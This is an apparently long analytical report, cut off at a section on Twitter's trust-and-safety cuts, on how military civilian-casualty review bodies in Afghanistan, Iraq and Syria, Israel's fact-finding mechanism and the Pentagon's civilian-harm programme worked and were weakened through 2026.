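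Ground combat seems to have become safer for civilians too. A NATO analysis cited by Kolenda and colleagues estimated that the chance of ISAF causing a civilian casualty in a ground engagement fell by about 80 percent between 2008 and 2014. Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* also found an overall decline in ISAF-caused casualties between 2010 and 2013, but the change differed between airpower and ground operations. The war as a whole did not become less deadly for Afghans. Science (2014) reported that ISAF recorded 1,685 Afghan civilians killed in 2013, when its count of civilian casualties was the highest since rigorous counting began.

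The cell's contribution to the improvement is much harder to isolate, because new commanders, stricter directives, better training, more surveillance aircraft and better data all arrived within about two years. Kolenda and colleagues express "high confidence" that the combination worked, and name leadership, training and data analysis as the most important factors. They also observe that by mid-2009, when the cell had existed for several months, the reforms so far had made no appreciable difference, so collecting data was evidently not enough without a commander who acted on it.

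Directives alone were not enough either. Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis examined them for the US military in the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010). The Nation (2013), drawing on that study and its own interviews, reported that the directives had been less effective than hoped. A later US Joint Staff review, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), compared several directives and found that they worked better when they addressed the actual causes of casualties. Some had accidentally taken away non-lethal options. A commander needs something like the cell to find out which causes matter.

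*From Principle to Practice*, a case study of American strategy in Afghanistan, argues that the US military made serious efforts to reduce deaths from airstrikes only when its doctrine began to stress winning over the population. Political and humanitarian groups had demanded more openness and accountability for years, with little immediate effect. If this is right, the cell depended on a particular strategy for winning the war, and a change of strategy could make it expendable.

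Many of the favourable assessments come from people involved in the reforms. Christopher Kolenda drafted counterinsurgency guidance for McChrystal and advised three ISAF commanders. Lewis co-wrote the 2010 study and a major 2022 assessment, and wrote the 2013 review. Their access to classified data and senior officers makes their accounts valuable, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The UN death counts are stronger evidence because the UN gathered them separately.

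Some soldiers and analysts objected that restraint was getting troops killed. Adjusted for troop numbers, US deaths in ground engagements rose 19 percent between 2006 and 2010, then fell 22 percent by 2012. Kolenda and colleagues attribute the rise to the arrival of new forces in Taliban strongholds. Most American combat deaths in 2010 came from roadside and suicide bombs rather than firefights. These figures make it unlikely that restraint caused many additional troop deaths, though they can't show what would have happened under looser rules.

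The complaint about delay was more justified. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he found that some subordinate commanders had added restrictions of their own. Strike requests lost time going up the chain of command, and opportunities passed. Petraeus banned the extra restrictions but required the officer approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present, with exceptions for danger to the troops. Civilian deaths from airstrikes stayed near their new, lower level after he removed these layers of approval.

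### After the mission shrank

ISAF's combat mission ended in 2014, and a smaller NATO mission took over its work. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. A US military investigation blamed human error compounded by failures of process and equipment, and found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement. Kolenda and colleagues took the attack as a warning that armies can quickly lose hard-won skills when leaders stop paying attention. One strike cannot establish a trend, but the later figures are consistent with their warning.

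By 2018 the air war had intensified again. Coalition aircraft dropped more than 7,362 bombs that year, and air operations killed at least 536 civilians, close to the 2008 level. During the same period the military cut the mitigation team, a backlog of reports built up, and the coalition stopped publishing data on civilian harm.

Rising tempo would explain the backlog, but the team was smaller because of a decision about priorities. Between 2009 and 2011, when commanders saw civilian deaths as a threat to the mission, they had enlarged the staff as strikes increased. The cuts also left the team with little spare capacity for a new surge.

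US and NATO forces had already failed to carry lessons from one war to the next. US forces in Iraq recorded more than 500 civilian casualties from escalation of force in the first half of 2005, then made changes that most observers judged successful. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no sign that those lessons had reached Afghanistan, where reliable casualty numbers began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. NATO's lessons from Afghan airstrikes also failed to reach the alliance's forces in Libya in 2011. The review attributed the problem to the lack of an office responsible for reducing civilian casualties across all US operations, although senior officers had that responsibility in Afghanistan.

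### The cell for the war on Islamic State

The American-led coalition began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in August 2014 and set up a casualty cell fairly quickly. The cell worked in harder conditions than the one in Kabul. The coalition had few troops on the ground, and the cell's staff could seldom visit a strike site or interview a witness. They relied heavily on video from aircraft, which can show a building collapse but not who was inside. According to one study of earlier Afghan cases, initial reviews of aerial evidence missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 incidents where ground investigators later confirmed them.

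The cell sorted allegations in two stages. Staff first made a credibility assessment, a short inquiry into whether a coalition strike had harmed civilians. Commanders could then order a fuller investigation. By April 2016 US Central Command (CENTCOM) had received 159 allegations. It had rejected 112, and 20 were still open. Investigators had looked into 27 and acknowledged deaths in 16.

A declassified list of 45 preliminary inquiries, running to the end of April 2015, shows that staff dismissed most of the allegations as "not credible" within 48 hours, often because they had too little information. Kolenda and colleagues compared one of these cases with research by Airwars, a monitoring group in London, and found that the military had overlooked publicly available evidence. Central Command replied that it looked into every allegation, including those made on Twitter, and used every means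 it had where its investigators could not go.

The resulting numbers looked implausibly low. By May 2016 Central Command had acknowledged 41 civilian deaths from US strikes, or one for every 227 airstrikes in the campaign. In Afghanistan in 2011, where the coalition had far better information from the ground, the rate was one for every 14. As the cell worked through more cases, the coalition acknowledged more deaths, and by 2021 its total was about 1,400 from some 35,000 strikes, or roughly one for every 25. Earlier undercounting explains only part of the increase, because the battles for Mosul and Raqqa in 2016 and 2017 were unusually deadly. Airwars put the minimum at about 8,000 deaths.

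In 2018 the Joint Staff reviewed the military's handling of civilian casualties at the request of Defense Secretary Jim Mattis. *Pentagon Review Calls for Changes* (Rempfer, 2019) reported that the review covered air and artillery strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Libya between 2015 and 2017, and recommended working more closely with humanitarian groups and declassifying investigations. The review also found that the military had learned of 58 percent of the civilian casualties it identified through outside reports. Without reports from journalists, charities and local witnesses, the military might have counted less than half as many casualties.

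Congress then ordered an independent assessment from the research organisation RAND. For *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 people, including members of the casualty cells, and studied assessments, investigations and strike data. They credited the cells with ensuring that the military assessed every report of a civilian casualty. But junior personnel often staffed the cells and had to learn on the job, because neither their commands nor their services formally trained them.

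Officially, an allegation was credible if it was more likely than not that a US or coalition strike had harmed civilians. McNerney and colleagues found that officials applied a higher standard in practice and rejected reports without making enough effort to get information from outside groups. This raises the risk that staff who are short of time will wrongly reject cases, because a cell can clear its caseload faster by dismissing reports that lack evidence than by looking for the evidence.

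Once the short assessments existed, commanders also gave lower priority to investigations, which resembles the trade-off Hollnagel described. Investigations were more useful because they are meant to establish why an incident happened, while assessments are meant to establish what happened. But investigations often took a long time, carried a stigma of wrongdoing and treated each incident as unrelated to the others. Some of the people involved in a strike never saw the results, so they could not learn from them.

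McNerney and colleagues also explained how the military could lose the lessons of one war before the next. It set up cells inside temporary task forces, and when active operations ended, commands had no clear process for taking over the data and duties. No part of the Defense Department was organised to track casualty trends over the years. The commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, which would fight any war against Russia or China, had no casualty cells. In such a war the caseload could rise far faster than in Syria, and untrained staff would have to build a system during the fighting.

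### Azmat Khan's analysis of the military's files

The most detailed outside test of the anti-Islamic State cell used the cell's own confidential credibility assessments, which the journalist Azmat Khan obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, published by The New York Times in December 2021, Khan analysed assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible, or about one in six.

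Khan compared the files with evidence from the ground, and the newspaper visited more than 100 casualty sites. According to the files, investigators had visited a strike site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases. Assessors rejected some claims after relying on incomplete strike logs or failing to find a place that an ordinary internet search could locate. They noted one possible violation of the rules of engagement across all the reports.

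The comparison also showed how the cell's methods distorted its findings on why strikes harmed civilians. According to the military's documents, its forces mistook civilians for fighters in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. An assessor who watches the same footage as the people who ordered the strike may well repeat their mistake. Vaughan described a similar weakness at NASA, where the safety staff relied on the engineers' own evidence.

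The sites were not a random sample, so the 17 percent figure cannot be applied to the whole air war. Witnesses may also not know that a neighbour belonged to Islamic State, or may have reasons to withhold it. The counts of site visits and interviews are more reliable because they come from the military's own records. A Central Command spokesman replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them. Khan's findings added to the pressure that led to the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm.

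### Talon Anvil and the self-defence category

Even a well-staffed cell has little effect if the strikes that most need review bypass it. In *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS*, also published by The New York Times in December 2021, Philipps, Schmitt and Mazzetti described such a case involving Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that chose targets in Syria between 2014 and 2019. It often had fewer than 20 people, who worked in shifts around the clock, and it directed a large share of the bombing. Former military and intelligence officials said it repeatedly got around the rules meant to protect civilians.

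Planned strikes required checks of intelligence and of the likely harm to civilians, which could take hours or days. A strike in self-defence could go ahead within minutes, because troops under attack cannot wait for a review. The category also covered the defence of allied forces, and officials said that operators stretched it to include targets that posed no immediate threat. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes told the newspaper that the task force that included Talon Anvil came to classify about 80 percent of them as self-defence. That figure is one officer's testimony, not a published count, but if it is accurate, most of the strikes bypassed the checks required for planned ones.

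Each of ISAF's directives preserved the right of self-defence, as any workable rule must. But Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and that it often happened in self-defence engagements, when troops misread innocent behaviour as a threat. The self-defence exception therefore removed scrutiny from strikes that were especially prone to error.

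Review after a strike was also vulnerable. Former officials said Talon Anvil's operators sometimes had drone cameras turned away just before a strike hit. Any later assessment would have lacked the evidence it depended on most. Lewis, who had seen classified casualty data for Syria, told the newspaper that the rate of civilian harm there was about ten times the rate in comparable operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. Urban fighting could explain part of the gap.

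The best-documented case is an American jet's bombing of a crowd beside a riverbank near the Syrian town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019, during the final battle against Islamic State. *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria* (Philipps and Schmitt, 2021) reported that an early military assessment put the dead at about 70. An Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a possible war crime and pressed for an investigation. The Pentagon's inspector general began an inquiry, but its report stalled and omitted the strike.

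Central Command said the strike was legitimate self-defence to protect allied Syrian forces who were under attack. It said the bombing had killed 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not determine whether the other 60 dead were fighters or civilians, partly because women and children sometimes fought for Islamic State. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, an Army officer outside the command that had carried out the strike.

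In findings released in May 2022, Garrett largely cleared the people involved. He concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded 15 other civilians. He also concluded that the ground commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. The commander had relied on information that turned out to be incomplete. But Garrett found that officers had missed reporting deadlines and had not followed the required procedures for investigating civilian casualties.

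Critics doubt the casualty figures, and an internal military review can't settle whether they are right. The findings on procedure are easier to accept because they went against the military's interest. A review system can be broken even when the strike was lawful, and at Baghuz the military gave a full official account only after three years and a newspaper investigation. Operational tempo may have encouraged officers to use the self-defence category, but it does not explain why the follow-up took so long after the battle.

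### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

The American cells answered to the commanders whose strikes they assessed. In Israel, a government commission led by the retired judge Jacob Turkel recommended in 2013 that the army establish a separate way of gathering facts about possible violations of the law of war. The army set up the General Staff Mechanism for Fact-Finding Assessments during the Gaza war of 2014. A senior officer leads it, and its members come from outside the chain of command responsible for the operation under review.

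The mechanism collects documents, footage and testimony and passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. It cannot stop an operation or bring charges. Its job is also narrower than the Afghan mitigation team's. It mainly screens individual incidents for possible crimes, so a pattern of lawful but avoidable deaths could fail to prompt any change in tactics.

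Cases have moved slowly. The army received about 500 complaints concerning some 360 incidents in the 2014 war. The most controversial was the bombardment of Rafah after Palestinian fighters captured an Israeli soldier on 1 August 2014. Four years later, in August 2018, the Military Advocate General announced a decision not to open a criminal investigation into it. The only prosecution from the war was of soldiers accused in a looting case.

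The Israeli human rights group Yesh Din followed the mechanism's cases from 2014 and later rounds of violence in Gaza. In *The General Staff Whitewashing Mechanism* (2024), it reported that the army had closed more than 80 percent of some 660 incidents without a criminal investigation. Yesh Din argues that the long preliminary stage delays real investigations until evidence has disappeared. It also objects that the Military Advocate General's office advises commanders on the legality of their operations and later decides whether to investigate them. Even if the mechanism is outside the chain of command, its findings go to an official who may have approved the policy in question.

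The war that began in October 2023 brought a far larger caseload. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, examined 52 incidents between then and June 2025 in which the army had said it would investigate harm to civilians or other wrongdoing by its forces. In August 2025 it reported that 46 of them (88 percent) had ended without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome. One had led to a prison sentence. The charity took its cases from English-language news reports, so they are not a complete record of the mechanism's work, and some of the unresolved cases were recent.

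The army argues that a civilian death is not in itself evidence of a crime. The law of war permits attacks on military targets that cause incidental civilian deaths, if these are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The army also says it must establish facts where fighting continues and Hamas operates among civilians. These obstacles are serious, and a low prosecution rate is not by itself proof that the mechanism is a sham. But these obstacles do not explain why the army so often leaves review outcomes unpublished for years.

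They also do not explain why some cases moved quickly. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, six of them foreigners. The mechanism investigated at the height of the war, and within four days the army had published its main findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. In March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 Palestinian medics and rescue workers near Rafah. The army changed its account after a video recovered from a victim's phone contradicted it, and the mechanism finished its inquiry within a month. Both killings drew intense international attention. The mechanism could evidently investigate a few cases quickly while operations continued, so the long delays in other cases reflect its caseload and the army's priorities.

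## The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, 2022 to 2026

The US military's civilian casualty cells in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria belonged to temporary headquarters, and much of what they learned was lost when those headquarters closed. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan for a permanent effort, which became the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme (CHMR). By the end of 2024 the programme had more than 150 staff, the backing of two federal laws and strong support among senior commanders. Only about two dozen people remained when the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026.

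### The design

Austin released the plan in August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which ranged from rewriting military doctrine to building a shared database of civilian harm. Officials drew on nine earlier studies, including work by RAND, and took up 61 of their 68 recommendations. Of the 133 actions, 99 were due by the end of September 2023, even though the department was still hiring the people to carry them out.

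Most of the staff worked in the combatant commands, the regional and specialised headquarters that run US military operations. Some mapped where civilians lived and which buildings and services they depended on. Others formed "red teams", which challenged the assumptions behind a planned strike. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes staff watching people go in and out of a building to tell whether it was a military headquarters or a school. Staff could also suggest a smaller bomb. After strikes, assessment cells received reports of casualties and looked for patterns.

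These experts advised commanders, who could ignore them, and had no authority to stop a strike. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operations member who led the programme's work on harm assessments, said in the Daily Herald's *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* that they neither decided on strikes nor reviewed their legality.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, near the Pentagon, trained people across the military, collected data and lent analysts to the commands, so that no command had to maintain every skill itself. The Center answered to the Army and cost $7 million a year. The whole programme cost about $80 million. A steering committee chaired by three senior officials was supposed to direct the work and settle problems.

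Congress gave the programme its legal basis in two provisions. The first, from 2018 (10 U.S.C. 134), requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior civilian official to oversee compliance. The policy must include a way for the public to submit allegations. The department did not issue the full policy until December 2023. The second provision, 10 U.S.C. 184, requires the Defense Secretary to operate the Center and lists nine purposes for it.

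### What the Inspector General found

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) began evaluating the programme in October 2024, when Austin was still in office, and published its report in May 2026. It found that, by February 2025, seven of the 11 objectives were "mostly complete" and four were partially complete, although an appendix to the report lists six and five.

"Mostly complete" was a lenient grade. An action qualified if more than half of the offices responsible for it had finished or looked likely to finish by September 2025, even if they had missed an earlier deadline. An objective qualified if more than half of its actions did. An objective could therefore, in principle, receive the grade before any office had finished its work. The objective that included the shared database was graded mostly complete even though users had found the database unusable in tests.

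The programme had nevertheless done a good deal. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, had revised eight doctrine manuals. Five of ten commands had drafted their own civilian-harm policies, and most had set up assessment cells. The auditors thought only 10 of the 133 actions were at risk of missing the final deadline of September 2025. By July 2025 they had changed their rating of all 11 objectives to "at risk" because offices had stopped work, and none of the objectives was complete at the deadline.

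Some of the programme's problems were older than the cuts:

- Hiring was slow. Officials from at least 14 parts of the department struggled to recruit qualified people, and then had to train them while also carrying out the plan.
- Responsibilities were unclear. The steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024, with less than a year left. Some of its assignments were as vague as "combatant commands".
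- Tracking was unreliable. Offices reported their own progress in a tool whose data one policy official called incomplete and inaccurate.
- Some tasks came in the wrong order. Officials were supposed to produce initial assessments of how priority allies protect civilians in fiscal year 2023, but the standards for these assessments were not ready until October 2024.

The Joint Staff standardised the words officers use for degrees of certainty, but did not set how certain they must be before treating something as a valid target. It also did not give assessment cells a minimum list of questions to answer or sources to consult. The programme had therefore not yet fixed two of the problems that prompted it, misidentified targets and thin assessments, which had been central failures of the earlier wars.

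The Joint Staff disputed much of this. It argued that the first objective was complete, that the committee had tracked progress through quarterly reports, and that nobody had asked it to set a threshold of certainty for targets. The Inspector General replied that the Joint Staff had provided no new evidence with its comments. But policy officials had refused to let the auditors watch a steering committee meeting or use the tracking tool.

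More basically, nobody had set out to measure whether the programme reduced harm. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. It recommended performance goals and measures, which the department declined to adopt. A year later, defenders of the programme could cite posts, manuals and courses but had no figures on civilian lives saved.

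### Collapse without an announced decision

Before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, officials had been ordered to submit plans for the Center's "disestablishment" on the first day of the new administration, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. In February the acting policy chief and the Army's civilian leadership each sent the new Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposals to abolish the Center or sharply shrink it. The Army also wanted to cancel the 2022 plan and the policy on civilian casualties.

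Hegseth had still not announced a decision on these proposals in April 2026, and by then little of the programme remained. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army stopped paying for the database, which was due to enter use in October 2025, and for the instructors who trained red teams. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center, and in June it requested a budget that largely eliminated the programme's posts.

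Some commands acted before any of those requests. An official at one command told the auditors that the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. Both choices made sense for the individual commands, because a commander who kept the staff might have had to reassign them within months. But each withdrawal made the rest of the programme less useful. Nobody could settle disputes between offices without a steering committee, and the remaining staff could not compare cases across commands without the database.

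Staff also left because they expected to lose their jobs. Fourteen of the Center's employees, about half its civilian workforce, were on probation and so were easy to dismiss. They could leave with a payment or stay and risk termination. All but two took the payment, and an Army official could then say that nobody had been fired.

Bryant said, however, that the Center's leaders received word in early 2025 that the Pentagon was going ahead with plans to halt all civilian-harm work and to fire or reassign nearly 170 people. If that is right, the commands were responding to a decision that Hegseth had in practice already made but not announced, rather than only anticipating one. The June budget request supports this account. An unannounced decision may have been harder to oppose, because there was no closure order for Congress or a court to examine.

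A few commanders resisted. Some changed the job descriptions of people they wanted to keep. Indo-Pacific Command finished its civilian-harm policy in May 2025, three months after the Army proposed scrapping the policy it was based on.

In June 2025 the Army moved the Center into its policy offices. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) quoted one Army official who called the move streamlining and another who called it "strategic sidelining". The article reported that the Army had shut the Center, but the Center survived in a much smaller form.

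### How many people remained

Published figures for the cuts differ, mainly because they cover different groups of people. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) also gives figures, drawing on an unreleased annual report by the Center itself. So does Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, which is by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict and uses that group's research.

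| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | a little under 200 | about two dozen | Defense One |
| Whole programme | more than 150 | about two dozen | Fadel and Bowman |
| Whole programme | more than 160 | about 10 percent | Just Security |
| The Center | 40 | nine | The Intercept |
| The Center | nearly 40 | seven | Just Security |
| Central Command | 16 | one | Defense One |
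| Central Command | 10 | one | The Intercept |

Differences in who was counted could explain the conflicting figures for the Center's staff. It had seven civilians and two members of the military at the end of 2025, so the lower count of seven probably leaves out the two in uniform. The 40 people it had at the start of that year included troops and contractors, which may be why early news reports gave a figure of about 30.

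The figure of just under 200 for the whole programme may include unfilled posts, while the figure of more than 160 covers people the department had hired by the end of 2024. The two figures for Central Command (CENTCOM) could differ for the same reason, but none of the accounts explains the gap. In every account, one person remained at the command. By any of these counts, the programme lost at least five-sixths of its staff.

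### The commanders' poll and the case for abolition

Early in 2025 Hegseth polled the heads of the combatant commands on whether to cut 65 percent of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One, revealed the results. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option. The heads of the commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

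The poll therefore shows that all respondents opposed closure. It is weaker evidence that they all wanted to keep every post, because the form did not offer that choice. CENTCOM did argue for keeping all 16 of its staff, and said it needed at least nine.

The commanders argued mainly that the programme made their forces more effective. CENTCOM's leaders wrote that it had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". They expected cuts to cause more misidentified targets and a poorer understanding of the battlefield. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the Inspector General that a strike on the wrong target also wastes ammunition and takes staff away from their usual work to deal with the consequences. Civilian deaths could damage alliances, strengthen local resistance and prolong a war.

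The department had not collected the data to test these predictions. They still deserve considerable weight, because the officers knew their superior's views and had little to gain by disagreeing with them. Commanders in Afghanistan had supported their casualty cell for similar reasons. A commander there could enlarge the cell, but the commanders who wanted the programme in 2025 did not control its budget.

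The case for abolition rested partly on redundancy. A draft Army memo described overlaps between the Center and the commands and proposed moving the money to "other war fighting priorities, including lethality and combat readiness". The programme did place staff in commands that had not recently carried out air or missile strikes, and a small central team might have served those commands more cheaply. But the Joint Staff disagreed that the programme was redundant. RAND had also warned in 2022 about the lack of casualty cells in the commands that would fight Russia or China, and trained staff are hard to find once a war has started. The savings were also small, as $80 million is about 0.005 percent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for 2027.

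Hegseth objected that concern for civilians had become an obstacle to fighting. He called for an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" and for "maximum lethality". Some military leaders agreed that the previous administration's layers of approval for strikes were slow and bureaucratic. Even an adviser without a veto can slow a strike if a commander feels obliged to answer every warning.

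But Hegseth dealt with the approval layers separately, by letting commanders order strikes without permission from above. The civilian-harm staff had no power to refuse a strike, so removing them lifted no formal restriction. General Erik Kurilla, who then led CENTCOM and would have felt any delay most directly, had asked for members of the civilian-harm team to take part in targeting.

### What the law preserved

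The two statutes kept the Center and the civilian-casualty policy alive. The Army wanted to get rid of both, and the department's request for repeal shows that its leaders thought they could not close the Center without Congress. Congress also appropriated $11.6 million for civilian-harm work in 2026 against the administration's wishes, according to Just Security, although it is unclear whether the Pentagon spent the money on it. A 2024 study had estimated that the programme needed $72.8 million.

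Neither law protected the programme's capacity. The policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told the auditors that the department complied with the first law because it had named a senior official, and with the second because the Center still had full-time staff. The Inspector General answered that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, and that the Center has specific tasks to perform. The database was meant to serve three of the Center's nine statutory purposes.

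The auditors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. On the day the report came out, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Neither statement led the department to restore any posts. An inspector general can only make recommendations, and Colby rejected the one to write a plan for complying with the two laws.

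The law also did not guarantee the Center access to operations. Defence officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate the most serious incidents, including the strike on a school in Iran. One said the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen. Bryant, whom the department forced out, believes Hegseth kept a remnant of the Center so he could claim to follow the law. Bryant has a grievance, but a serving official agreed with that account, and the staffing figures come from the Center's own report.

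The Center survives almost in name only, though its nine employees still do some work. They have developed a prototype AI assistant that analyses data on the civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-hour task to 18 minutes. Several Army units have asked for it. That result concerns speed, but an assessment protects civilians only if it is accurate and strike planners use it.

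### Yemen and Minab

The argument over how the cuts affected civilians centres on two episodes. The first was the 52-day air and naval campaign against the Houthis in Yemen in spring 2025. Defense One puts the toll at 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded, with most of the deaths in two strikes. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the same number of deaths for all US operations in 2025, excluding strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. If both accounts are right, the Pentagon acknowledged no civilian deaths from its other operations on land that year. Airwars collected reports of at least 224 civilians killed in the Yemen campaign, about as many as in the previous 23 years of American attacks there.

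The timing of the Yemen campaign makes it weak evidence about the effects of losing staff. According to the Center's report, commands gradually reduced or ended their teams, finishing by the end of September 2025, so some of CENTCOM's specialists were probably still in place during the campaign. If so, planners may not have been consulting them, which would make bypass a better explanation than understaffing. Otherwise, their advice failed to prevent the two deadliest strikes, and the programme was less effective than its supporters believed.

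The second episode came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Accounts of the death toll range from more than 150 to more than 160, and most of the dead were children. By then CENTCOM had one civilian-harm specialist. Early reports on the military's investigation attributed the strike to outdated US intelligence.

That explanation makes a link to the cuts plausible, because the civilian-environment teams' job was to keep planners up to date on the people and buildings around a target. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Fadel and Bowman more cautiously report that there "could be a connection" between the cuts and the school strike.

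The cuts caused the Minab deaths only if a full team would have checked that target, discovered that the building was a school, and persuaded the commander to remove it from the list. The first step is far from certain, because CENTCOM struck more than 11,000 targets in the war's first 29 days, nearly 700 for each member of a team of 16. But planners probably chose many of the first day's targets long before the war, when a full team would have had more time to check them, and staff could have given priority to sites near schools and hospitals.

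Whether the team would have found the error depends on what information it had. In February 2025, before most of the cuts, the auditors found that the commands' intelligence products did not yet include the new knowledge of the civilian environment. By the following year, a fully staffed team might have supplied more recent information, or it might have relied on the same outdated intelligence as everyone else. The last step seems the most likely of the three, because a commander has no military reason to bomb a school.

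Other changes could have raised the toll in both campaigns. Allam reports that the administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force, widened the categories of permitted targets and exaggerated threats. It also fired inspectors general. All of this happened within about a year of the staff cuts, so comparing civilian deaths before and after cannot isolate the effect of any one change. The wars also differed in scale and terrain from earlier operations.

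The investigation could answer part of the question by establishing who last checked the intelligence on the school, when, and whether the programme would normally have done so. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who had succeeded Kurilla at CENTCOM, told Congress that the investigation would end soon, but it was still open at the end of August. According to the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, the committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to report on the investigation.

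### What tempo did and what policy did

The damage to post-strike reviews is easier to trace than the damage to civilians. In May 2026 a senator asked Cooper whether CENTCOM had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools. Cooper said it had not, although department policy required it to. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the allegations and only the Minab allegation matched an American strike. The command had one active investigation after using 13,629 munitions.

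A small number of investigations does not by itself prove neglect, because Israel was also bombing Iran. Sources told Fadel and Bowman that scores of incidents deserved at least a first review, but that Israeli strikes had caused many of them. Assessors must first establish which country carried out each strike, and a weekend was very little time to do that for 40 sites.

Forty allegations would have meant four cases each for a ten-person team, a manageable load even in a fast war, but all 40 for a single specialist. The loss of staff explains the delay in this case better than the pace of operations does, although Just Security also raises the possibility that the command lacked the will to investigate.

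Similar trouble followed a smaller operation, the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, but learned that the command had no way to receive such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center, which by then had a staff of nine.

Operational tempo cannot explain the cuts. The order to plan the Center's closure came on the administration's first day, and the proposals to dismantle the programme came in February 2025, before the Yemen campaign and a year before the war with Iran. The cuts did not come from commanders asking to drop work they were too busy to do. Tempo also does not explain the slow hiring and vague assignments of 2022 to 2024, when most commands were not carrying out strikes.

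A faster tempo made the effects of the cuts worse, because strikes and allegations rose sharply after the specialists had left and a smaller staff had far more to check. Hegseth was partly responsible for both the heavier workload and the staff cuts, since he wanted faster, less restricted operations and treated the civilian-harm staff as an obstacle to them. His policy reflected a belief about tempo, but the department cut the staff before any surge in work had tested that belief.

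### The proposal to restore 70 posts

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a new memo whose only option was to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff. Four months earlier he had told the auditors that the department needed no plan to comply with the law. Defense One attributes the reversal to pressure from Congress and from within the military, after strikes in Yemen and Iran had drawn criticism around the world. The commanders who had answered the 2025 poll supported the proposal, and one defence official said the programme would be "dead" without them.

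Colby described the 70 posts as 35 percent of the original programme, the same share that the mildest option in the poll would have left. The department, having lost most of its experienced staff, would thus return to the option nine commanders had chosen more than a year earlier. Every regional command could rebuild its team.

The Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, though it would still have no authority to stop strikes. The move could matter more than the number of posts. The Army, which ran the Center, had asked to close it, whereas the Joint Staff had defended the programme. Officials also expected the move to give the Center more standing and make it easier to work with the Navy and Air Force, which carry out most of the current strikes.

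In his memo, Colby justified the 70 posts as necessary to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay compensation. These tasks all come after a strike, but the commanders had mainly valued the help their staff gave beforehand. A programme limited to those tasks would meet more of the department's legal duties but would not necessarily make later strikes safer.

Hegseth had not signed the proposal by 31 August 2026. In September, officials from several countries met at NATO headquarters in Belgium to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

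## Trust-and-safety teams at social media companies

Trust-and-safety teams review new features before launch, and their moderators and software remove abusive posts and accounts afterwards. Twitter and Meta, the two best-documented companies, weakened this work for different reasons. A new owner cut Twitter's staff within months. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reorganised its reviews over several years, partly to release products faster.

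### The cuts at Twitter

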